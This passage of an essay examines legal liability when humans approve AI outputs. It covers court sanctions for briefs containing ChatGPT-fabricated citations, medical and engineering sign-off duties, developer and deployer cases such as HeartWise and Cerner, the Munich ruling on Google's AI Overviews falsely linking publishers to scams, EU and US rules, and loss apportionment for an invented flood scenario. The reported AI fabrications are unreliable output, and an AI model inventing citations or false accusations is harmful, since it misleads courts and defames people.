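The judge found that all five had broken Rule 11, because the duty to make a reasonable inquiry cannot be delegated. She fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. Two senior lawyers who had never read the briefs had to pay $3,000 each. They argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect a lawyer from outside the firm. The judge replied that they could have chosen not to sign. She told the firm's managing member to introduce procedures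 for checking citations, since a ban without training or enforcement gave little assurance.

The fourth lawyer was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who files documents for colleagues from elsewhere. He had read the briefs on the day they were due but trusted the others on the citations. The judge sanctioned him too. The fifth, a junior associate, had made small edits to the main brief and had no instructions to review its substance. The judge found that he had broken the rule but released him from further sanctions, because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

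Other courts have punished local counsel. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* describes a case in which the judge fined two local lawyers $1,000 each for signing filings they had not helped to write. The judge also removed all four lawyers and cancelled the trial. A Delaware judge was more lenient with a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only the other two.

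Signing without reading is therefore itself a breach, although judges often punish it less than the original carelessness. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice also considered the conduct of people other than the signer. The trainee barrister had drafted an evasive reply to the council's complaint about the missing cases. The supervising solicitor told his paralegal to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". The judges referred the solicitor to his regulator. They cleared the paralegal because internal emails and notes showed that she had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases and passed everything to her supervisor.

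### Doctors and the final judgment

Doctors rarely have anything like the case database, because the right diagnosis may become clear only months later. Professional bodies therefore look at the doctor's competence and reasons. For most medical decisions, the American Medical Association's policy on AI calls for a qualified person who can intervene in or override the system's output. It defines this person as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI.

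The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published advice in 2024 that adds a duty to explain. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record the reason.

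A medical board can apply such standards to doctors who never meet the patient. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an insurer's medical director in Arizona had refused to authorise a gallbladder operation that the patient's surgeon considered necessary. The director argued that he was making an insurance decision, which was outside the board's authority. The Arizona Court of Appeals held that he had made a medical decision, so the board could investigate him. By this reasoning, doctors who sign an insurer's automated denials in batches could face discipline even if patients sue only the company.

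The American Medical Association's definition is sensible for a scan that a radiologist could read alone. It is harder to apply when software does something no doctor can do. For example, an AI system can estimate someone's risk of heart disease from a photograph of the retina, but a doctor cannot confirm the estimate from the same photograph.

### Hazard scientists and the limits of their advice

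Volcanologists and seismologists don't usually put a professional seal on their advice, and in most countries no licensing body can expel them for bad advice. Their codes are useful mainly because they distinguish giving advice from making decisions.

In 1999 a committee of the international volcanologists' association published guidelines on professional conduct during volcanic crises. It urged scientists to work as a team, give the public one consistent message, and avoid being too alarming or too reassuring. Decisions about evacuation belong to the officials responsible for public safety.

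After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government convened an international commission on earthquake forecasting, chaired by the seismologist Thomas Jordan. The commission recommended that authorities decide in advance which protective measures to take at which probabilities. Jordan later argued for separating scientific advisers, who estimate the hazard, from officials, who weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed disaster.

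The flood agency has combined these two jobs in a single click. Suppose the system puts the chance of a flood at 10% and recommends no warning. The 10% is a factual estimate about the river, but whether that chance justifies waking thousands of people is a policy question, which the agency could have settled before the shift began. Because the approval does not separate the two, the officer appears to vouch for both.

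This separation can also give scientists an excuse to stay silent. At L'Aquila, the scientists left the public message to an official who got the science wrong. A sensible division of labour would still require advisers to speak up when somebody misrepresents their advice.

### The check behind the signature

| Profession | What the signer vouches for | Typical check | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
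| Engineers | Work under their direction and control | Recalculating; testing the design against regulations | State licensing boards |
| Lawyers | Arguments with a basis in law | Reading the cited cases | Courts; professional regulators |
| Doctors | A medical judgment they are trained to make | Examining the patient or the records | Medical boards |
| Hazard scientists | An assessment of the hazard | Comparing it with measurements and current science | Usually only employers and courts |

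In all of these examples, signing meant vouching for a check that the signer could have made. The missing safety features were visible in the engineer's plans, and any of the five Kansas lawyers could have looked up the cases. None of these rulings punished a signer for an error that a proper check would have missed.

"Could have made" has to cover more than the last few seconds before signing. The local lawyer in Kansas received the briefs on the day they were due, but he could have refused to sign them. The same reasoning is less fair to a duty officer who has 120 recommendations to review in a shift and cannot change the roster.

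### When nobody can check the output

The rule is hard to apply to an opaque risk score. Suppose the flood system displays only "Risk 2 out of 10: no warning". Under the engineers' code, a person who cannot understand the output should not put a seal on it. For the signature itself, that is a better answer than saying that an officer who approves the score has broken no promise because no check was possible. If people will rely on an approval as evidence of a check, it is misleading to approve something that nobody can check.

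The guidance for English judges, which the High Court of Justice quotes, is similarly cautious. It calls AI tools a poor way to find "new information you cannot verify independently", though they may be useful as reminders of material the user would recognise as correct. If applied strictly, the guidance would rule out many of the most valuable uses of AI, including the retinal test.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more permissive view in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had seen a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant could see how it had calculated the score. The court allowed judges to consider such scores if they came with a written warning about their limitations. The score could not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long,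 and the judge had to give other reasons for the sentence. Requiring other reasons protects against relying on the score alone, but a judge who has seen a high score may find it easy to think of them.

A reviewer can still check some things about an opaque score, such as whether the system used the right gauge readings and whether current conditions resemble those it was tested in. The reviewer can also check the system's record. If it gave a 2% chance of flooding in each of 1,000 past cases, about 20 floods should have followed. If there were 60, its estimates were about three times too low, an error nobody could have found by studying a single score.

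Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A larger test gives more reassurance. If 30 summaries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, someone would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

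Testing on that scale is a reasonable substitute for understanding each output when new cases resemble the old ones. It is least reliable for rare events such as extreme floods, because few past examples exist. The testing is also the job of the agency or the developer, so the officer cannot honestly vouch for it by signing. A specialised product is not enough reassurance either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools designed to base answers on retrieved documents.

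### Refuse, state a limit or escalate

A reviewer who cannot make the necessary check still has three choices.

The first is to refuse. This works well for an engineer or a lawyer, because an unsealed drawing or an unsigned brief normally can't be used. Refusing may achieve nothing at the flood agency. If the officer refuses to approve a recommendation not to warn and the system sends no warning by default, the residents are no safer. Before relying on refusal as a safeguard, someone has to establish what happens after a refusal.

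The second is to sign with a stated limit. The officer could write: "Upstream gauges checked at 02:10 and steady. Rainfall estimate not checked." A supervisor can then see exactly what remains to be done. Such a note is of little use if the same sentence appears on every approval, or if nobody reads it. Some duties do not allow this approach. A lawyer cannot satisfy Rule 11 by adding a note that nobody has read the cases. In Case 24-2, the engineer had clearly marked her report as a draft, but the label played no part in the board's reasoning.

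The third is to escalate the decision to someone with more time, knowledge or authority. The NSPE code requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. The American Bar Association's model rules give junior lawyers some protection when they follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable ethical question. A lawyer's duty to read the cases before signing is hardly debatable, which helps explain why the Kansas associate was in breach even though the judge did not fine him.

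Escalation protects a reviewer best when there is a record of it, as the paralegal in *Ayinde* found. The duty officer should therefore report the workload in writing, as well as individual doubtful cases. Emailing a manager that 20 seconds is too short to check the gauges would not excuse every later approval, but it would make it much harder for the agency to claim it thought somebody was checking them.

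## Judging the deployer and the developer

Once a duty officer has told a manager in writing that 20 seconds is too short, the agency has to explain why it kept the roster. Such bad planning is the deployer's own fault, but a deployer may also have to pay for a reviewer's mistake or for a defect in software it bought. Courts judge a developer mainly on how it designed the system, what it told customers about known dangers and what it promised in its advertising.

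### What a careful deployer does

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act lists duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must choose suitable overseers, support them, and follow the developer's instructions. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and make sure any data they feed in is relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities.

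These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Flood warnings do not clearly appear on the list, so Article 26 may never bind the flood agency. A court could still treat the article as a description of what careful deployers do.

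Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test a system on its own cases before relying on it, although a model that works on one river may fail on another. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI came closer in September 2025 with guidance on using AI responsibly. It asks hospitals to find out how the developer tested a tool and whether those tests reflect their own patients. It also asks them to train staff for their particular roles, keep monitoring the tool after introducing it, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could use it to show a jury what a careful hospital would have done.

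Neither document sets a minimum time for each review, so the deployer has to work that out. A careful flood agency would run data from past floods through the system and measure how long an officer needs to spot the errors. If each review takes four minutes, 120 recommendations fill the entire shift, and the agency has to hire more officers or send fewer recommendations for human review.

The agency should also avoid penalising officers who reject recommendations or who, like the Cigna doctor, take time to read files. Not every rejection deserves praise, because an officer who overrides the system at random will cause false alarms. Appraisals should depend on whether the officer had good reasons at the time, not on the number of rejections or whether the river rose.

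### When a deployer pays for other people's mistakes

An employer is usually liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, which is why the Brisbane claimants sued the dam engineers' employers. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* examines how this and other existing rules apply to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, which published it in July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but Mills & Reeve, in *FutureProof* (2026), expects it to influence judges.

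Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee did something wrong while using it. Flooded residents who rely on vicarious liability therefore have to prove that the duty officer was careless, and any evidence that the officer had no time to check the recommendation weakens their case. They would do better to argue that the agency itself was careless in drawing up the roster.

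Some organisations also owe duties that they cannot delegate. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England. If an AI diagnostic tool is defective, the trust cannot escape liability to the patient by blaming the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that the trust must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians adequately. The trust can try to recover money from the developer, under an indemnity clause or by seeking a contribution in court. Holding the trust liable is fairer to patients, who would struggle to work out whether the software or the hospital failed. But the statement excludes issues specific to public authorities' use of AI, so it is an uncertain guide to the flood agency.

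In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the hospital may not be vicariously liable for them. Some states therefore impose duties directly on hospitals. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required hospitals to take reasonable care over their equipment and in selecting doctors, supervising patient care and adopting adequate rules. A badly chosen AI tool would fall under the duty over equipment, and an impossible review quota would fall under the duty to adopt adequate rules.

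### HeartWise and the clinic's final decision

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Alabama in August 2015 to have his heart checked. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic had licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff performed the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

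The report described the ultrasound of Sampson's heart as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner essentially gave him a clean bill of health. Sampson died 17 days later from an inherited heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial court ruled for all of them before trial.

The Alabama Supreme Court reached a more complicated result in *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) than press accounts suggest. According to those accounts, the software company avoided liability because the doctors kept the final decision.

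| Allegation | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Diagnosis was the doctors' job; no evidence of error in HeartWise's own work |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked for judgment on this allegation |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | No evidence that its waiting-room materials changed what he did |

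The licence agreement gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", which helped HeartWise. The widow accused the company of misreading tests and missing a diagnosis, tasks the agreement left to the doctors. But the court said that entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in the software were HeartWise's responsibility. The widow had not alleged a mistake in either, and had no evidence of one. She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but her complaint had not said so and her experts had not testified to it. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to a developer whose system wrongly labels a dangerous result as normal.

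Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, testifying that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said explicitly that he was not criticising HeartWise. On that evidence, the main failure was the deployer's choice of tool for this patient.

The fraud allegation concerned advertising. HeartWise told the court that its product was a screening programme, not a diagnostic one, but in its brochure it had promised to save patients "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Sampson's mother remembered the family looking at the company's website before they went, but she also thought he would have gone on the advice of his sister, a nurse. The evidence of reliance was therefore mixed, though the judges considered it strong enough for a jury. They did not decide whether the claims were false or had contributed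 to his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court.

The court revived the negligence allegations against the doctors on purely procedural grounds. One justice would have refused even that, because the widow had not first asked the trial court to correct its mistake. One of the doctors, who had reviewed the HeartWise report, said nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died, which could matter at a trial. The contract left the final decision to the clinic, but it could not ensure that anyone there examined the evidence for it.

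### The approval screen as a design defect

The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) concerned ordinary hospital software, not AI, but the alleged defect was in the sign-off. In April 2016 a surgeon in Virginia removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon and sound an alarm if it fell.

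The surgeon entered the order at 4:34 pm in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" and "once" from two menus. She didn't know that "once" triggered a default start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The entry screen still showed 4:34 pm. The correct time appeared only on a second screen, at the bottom of a list of 30 orders. She would have had to scroll across several screens to see every detail, but she approved all 30 orders at once, as the software allowed.

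Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night. The surgeon found him unresponsive at about 10:30 the next morning, and he was left with brain damage. His grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner. The appeal judges reversed that ruling by two votes to one and sent the claims back for trial. Their opinion does not bind later courts.

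The majority thought a jury could find design defects in a screen that displayed the wrong start time and a system that let doctors approve orders without looking at them. The claimant's experts relied on published usability standards for medical records software. One standard calls for "forgiveness", meaning that software should help users avoid mistakes and recover from them. Cerner's product had a government safety certification, but the claimant could still prove a defect by showing that the product broke an industry standard or failed to meet users' reasonable expectations.

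Cerner also argued that the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital had caused the injury. The majority replied that an injury can have several legal causes and that the claimant did not have to rule out the others. To avoid liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence had entirely displaced its own as a cause. The court also distinguished the deployer's settings from the developer's design. The hospital chose the 10:00 default, but Cerner had hard-coded the misleading display, so the hospital could not change it.

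The claim that Cerner had failed to warn users rested partly on a 2009 complaint from another hospital, where a doctor had reported that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Cerner responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The majority thought this could show that Cerner knew of the danger, and that Cerner owed a warning to the surgeon as well as to the hospital that had bought the software.

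Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, called it a "many hands" case in which the software company's role was remote. The surgeon had missed a correctly displayed time on the second screen, and nurses had skipped a check of Taylor's vital signs and missed a separate order for the same monitoring. Staff had used the software for six years without a similar accident. He also feared that such lawsuits would discourage useful products.

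His account of the hospital's failures is persuasive, but it doesn't clear Cerner. A designer can foresee that people who approve 30 items at once will sometimes miss the last one. An AI developer whose product lets reviewers approve a batch of recommendations without reading them would face the same criticism. The six years without an accident are some evidence of how dangerous the design was, but they would be stronger evidence if somebody had checked for delayed orders that happened to do no harm.

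### The learned-intermediary doctrine

Developers who sell to professionals have another possible defence, which comes from American cases about prescription drugs. The learned-intermediary doctrine works as follows:

1. A manufacturer must warn about dangers that it knows of or should know of.
2. Patients can get a prescription drug only through a doctor, who knows their history and can weigh the risks for them.
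3. The manufacturer therefore meets its duty by warning the doctor adequately, and does not also have to warn the patient.
4. If the doctor ignores an adequate warning, the patient's failure-to-warn claim against the manufacturer fails, but the patient can still sue the doctor.
5. If the warning was inadequate, the patient can pursue the manufacturer, but usually has to prove that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision.

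For example, a company might warn doctors that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease. If a doctor prescribes it to such a patient anyway, the doctor is the one who had the information and failed to use it.

The doctrine limits claims about warnings, so it would not normally defeat a claim about a defective design or fraudulent advertising. Courts have also made exceptions. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that advertises a drug directly to patients cannot rely on the doctrine in the usual way. Software companies can also appeal to patients directly, as HeartWise does on its website. However, the Alabama judges relied on the licence agreement and the lack of evidence, not on this doctrine.

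### Should the doctrine protect AI developers?

US courts already apply the learned intermediary doctrine to many medical devices, and regulators class much diagnostic AI as a device, so its developers can try to use the defence now. Their strongest argument is that a doctor can examine the patient, whom the developer will never meet. A patient also has little use for a technical warning that a system performs worse on images from one brand of scanner, but the hospital can switch to a different tool and the radiologist can check those images more carefully.

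But the comparison with drugs assumes that the doctor can tell from the warning when to be careful. A warning about kidney disease identifies the patients at risk. If a developer can say only that 5% of its system's outputs are wrong, the reviewer still doesn't know which ones. Matthias saw a similar difficulty with manuals for machines that learn.

The doctrine also depends on the doctor exercising independent judgment. An AI recommendation may influence the judgment that is supposed to correct it, whereas a drug does not affect how a doctor reads its warning label. Doctors also generally choose which drug to prescribe, while a hospital often chooses the AI system and how much time doctors have to use it. If human approval were enough to protect developers, they would have a reason to insist on it whether or not it caught errors.

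A developer's defence that it gave a warning should depend on whether the person warned could act on it. Suppose the developer tells the flood agency that its system is unreliable during snowmelt, and the agency never passes this on to the duty officer. The developer has a good defence, and the agency is at fault. If the developer says only that users should verify all outputs, it has given nobody a practical way to avoid the error.

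### Can a developer tell users to check?

A German court considered a similar argument about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026 the overviews falsely connected two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. None of the web pages linked in the overviews made that connection. The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information.

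On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the statements. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the AI had combined the sources in its own words and added claims they did not contain. Only Google could influence the system and its algorithms.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline that readers understand without opening the paper. They pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources.

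That last argument applies to many AI products sold to professionals. A developer cannot convincingly advertise how much time its system saves and then argue that customers should have redone the work. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to these products. A doctor or duty officer has agreed to check on behalf of others, while someone using a search engine has no duty to protect the publishers. The court also awarded no damages. It ordered Google to stop, which under German law does not require proof of fault.

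Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Other judges might not adopt it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin court took a different view on 1 June, in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. The judges thought users understood such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling.

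### Europe's new rules on defective software

The Munich judges noted that the AI Act itself lets injured parties only complain to a regulator, alongside whatever remedies other laws provide. For physical injury or property damage, the most important of those laws will be the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the previous rules, though an update that substantially changes a system can count as a new release.

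The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release.

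Proving a defect in an AI system could otherwise be nearly impossible for an injured person. Claimants who present enough evidence to make their case plausible can therefore ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm
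- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, the developer's liability to the victim is also not reduced when someone else's carelessness, such as the reviewer's, contributed to the harm along with a defect. But the rules, like the 2022 proposal, cover only harm to natural persons, and they exclude property used exclusively for professional purposes.

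A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue people and organisations for carelessness involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The withdrawal matters less for sign-offs. According to its introductory text, the proposal did not need to cover cases in which AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision, because the harm could be traced to that person in the usual way. The proposal did not account for a reviewer who approves the advice in seconds. An injured person in the EU may now find it easier to sue the developer, under the new product rules, than the deployer, whose carelessness must still be proved under national law.

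### Why British claimants still need to prove fault

British law has no equivalent for most AI systems. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but the UK taskforce thinks software on its own is unlikely to count as goods. The Act would cover a robot containing AI but probably not a cloud service that gave the same bad advice. Whittaker reports that the Law Commission intends to review this. Whether software is a product is also less settled in America than the Cerner case suggests. Boranian (2022) found it noteworthy that nobody in that case seemed to have disputed the point.

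Most British claims will therefore depend on negligence. The taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A company that supplies a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee, or that others did not test enough. If the flood developer had built its product on another company's language model, the residents would have a better case against the flood developer than against that company, because the developer knew what the product was for.

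Deployers can be criticised for not using AI, as well as for using it badly. Mills & Reeve cite the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours. Human review can have mixed legal effects. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that reviewing an AI-generated statement may make someone its publisher, and so liable for defamation. But Whittaker notes that several defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that nobody reviewed.

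### California's ban and a federal proposal

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make developers or deployers automatically liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that somebody else was at fault. They are likely to name the human reviewer, so the law could encourage companies to use the reviewer's approval as a defense now that they cannot blame the AI.

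A federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, would go much further in the developer's favour. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about the model and document its known failures and appropriate uses. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

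The RISE Act resembles the learned-intermediary doctrine but would give developers broader protection, because it is not limited to claims about warnings. Its disclosure requirement is useful because professionals cannot allow for weaknesses they don't know about. But a developer could document a confusing approval screen and still leave the doctor to deal with it, even though redesigning the screen would be safer and only the developer can do that. The bill would not shield developers from claims of fraud or recklessness, so a claim like the one about HeartWise's advertising could still go ahead. It also might not protect the company that supplied the flood agency, because a duty officer without a professional licence may not count as a professional under the bill.

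## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and reviewer

Residents harmed by a flood might prove both that the developer sold the agency a defective system and that the agency gave its duty officer too little time to catch the error. A court would then have to decide what each mistake caused and what share of the loss each party should bear. Contracts and insurance can then shift the cost to another party.

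### Two causes of one loss

Suppose a warning would have let residents avoid 70% of the €10 million loss in the invented flood. The river would have destroyed the other €3 million worth of property even with a warning, so nobody owes compensation for that part, and the dispute is over the remaining €7 million.

The software defect easily passes the but-for test. If the system had recommended a warning, the officer would almost certainly have approved it.

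Whether the hurried approval caused the loss is less clear. Suppose that, of every 100 wrong recommendations the system makes, hurried officers catch 10 and careful officers catch the same 10 plus another 50. The officer on duty missed this one, so it is among the 90 that hurried officers miss. Careful officers would catch 50 of those 90, or about 56%. Civil courts usually ask what is more likely than not, so 56% is just enough to make the hurried approval a cause of the whole €7 million. If careful officers caught only 50 of the 100, the figure would be 40 in 90, or 44%, and the claim based on the hurried approval would fail completely.

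Some American states avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. Under that approach, the residents would get 56% of €7 million, or about €3.9 million. It suits statistical evidence better, but a court would have to extend it from medical cases to flooded property.

Anyone making a claim about the roster must also prove that the officer would have used extra time to check. The officer's behaviour on quiet nights would be good evidence.

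The developer may argue that the officer's approval broke the chain of causation between the defect and the flood, but it would face the same difficulty that Cerner, the hospital software company, faced when it blamed the surgeon and nurses.

### Comparative fault

Dividing a loss among several responsible parties is called apportionment. Under comparative fault, the court assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and victims who were careless recover less. Under the older common-law rule, a victim who was even slightly careless could recover nothing.

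American states still differ on how much fault bars a victim from recovering damages. Someone who is 67% responsible for their own injury recovers 33% of the loss in a state with "pure" comparative fault. In most states the same person recovers nothing, because the law bars claims by anyone who bears more than half the fault. The flooded residents did nothing wrong, so the percentages matter mainly to the developer and the agency.

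Judges and jurors set these percentages without a formula. English judges consider how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage, much as the trial judge did with the four Brisbane dam engineers. American jurors often just write a number on a verdict form.

### Putting numbers on the defect and the hurried review

A calculation can at least show how the loss would be divided based on causation alone. The table gives the loss residents could expect to avoid in each situation, assuming officers always approve a correct recommendation to warn.

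| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Defective software | €0.7m | €4.2m |
| Defect fixed | €7m | €7m |

Careful review alone would have reduced the actual loss by €3.5 million, and fixing the defect alone would have reduced it by €6.3 million. Doing both would also have saved €6.3 million, because the officer would have had no error to catch once the software was fixed. Adding the two savings together would therefore count the €3.5 million twice.

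The Shapley value is a way of handling this overlap. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. It considers every order in which the contributions could arrive and averages what each one adds:

- If the developer fixes the defect first, the fix saves €6.3 million and careful review then adds nothing.
- If the agency introduces careful review first, the review saves €3.5 million and the fix then adds €2.8 million.
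- The defect's average is therefore €4.55 million, or 72% of the total.
- The hurried review's average is €1.75 million, or 28%.

These averages add up to €6.3 million rather than €7 million because even a hurried officer had some chance of catching the error. That night the officer missed it, so the residents lost the full €7 million. Dividing that loss in the same proportions gives about €5.1 million for the defect and €1.9 million for the hurried review.

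The result depends heavily on how many errors a careful review would have caught. If *h* is the fraction of errors that hurried officers catch and *c* the fraction that careful ones catch, the hurried review's share is (*c* − *h*) / [2(1 − *h*)]. That share reaches 50% when careful officers catch everything, and it cannot go higher if fixing the defect would have solved the whole problem. If careful officers caught only 20% of errors, it would be about 6%. So a developer that blames the review needs evidence that a slower reviewer would have done much better, not just that this one was quick.

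### From causes to parties

The 28% measures the effect of a hurried review, and the agency should bear that share because its roster set the pace. An officer who had spare time and did not use it would be responsible for some of the 28%, though the agency, as the employer, would normally still have to pay.

The agency should bear part of the developer's 72% if it ignored a specific warning from the developer or skipped tests that would have revealed the defect.

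A court weighing fault could reasonably choose other percentages, because the Shapley value measures how much each remedy would have helped, not how badly anyone behaved. If no reasonable test would have revealed the defect, but the agency's managers had read the officer's email about 20-second reviews and kept the roster, the developer would owe nothing in negligence and the agency could owe all €7 million. The developer could still have to pay under strict product liability, but the court would then have to compare a faultless company's defect with a manager's careless decision, without a common scale for the two. If the developer had instead hidden complaints about missed floods, its share could reasonably exceed 72%.

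Giving equal weight to both orders is also a choice. The defect came first, and the officer had the last chance to stop the error. Some judges and jurors will think that last chance deserves extra weight, which can make the officer a moral crumple zone.

A more practical problem is that an agency may never have measured its reviewers' catch rates. It could do so by planting errors in ordinary shifts, but if it hasn't, the experts on each side would have to argue over estimates.

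### Charging whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Another approach puts the whole loss on one party. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent future accidents.

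Suppose fixing the flood system's defect would have cost the developer €200,000 once. The agency would need about one more officer on every shift to spend four minutes on each recommendation. With three shifts a day and each officer working 200 shifts a year, it would have to hire between five and six more officers, at a cost of about €330,000 a year if each costs €60,000. It seems the developer could have prevented the damage for less money, and its fix would also have prevented more of it.

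If the defect would cause such a loss once in 20 years, careful review of this river section would save an average of €175,000 a year, about half what the extra officers would cost. American judges sometimes treat omitting a precaution as careless only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. By that test, the agency was not careless in declining to hire the officers, unless they would also have caught enough errors elsewhere on the river to justify their cost.

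But having the officer review only the ten sections most likely to flood would have cost the agency almost nothing. If this section would have been among those ten, the agency is the cheapest avoider. The answer depends on which precautions the court considers, and each side will leave out those that hurt its case.

The cheapest-avoider principle is most useful for ruling people out. A duty officer who cannot change the software or the roster will rarely be the cheapest avoider. The principle is cruder than comparative fault for dividing the loss, because the agency would pay nothing if the developer could have prevented the harm for slightly less.

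### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict dividing blame between a developer and the user of its system arose from a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

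McGee settled with the plaintiffs before trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together these sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensatory damages. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, a rule that could have let the plaintiffs collect the whole amount from Tesla.

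The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The percentages of fault therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla has to pay.

#### What was wrong with the car?

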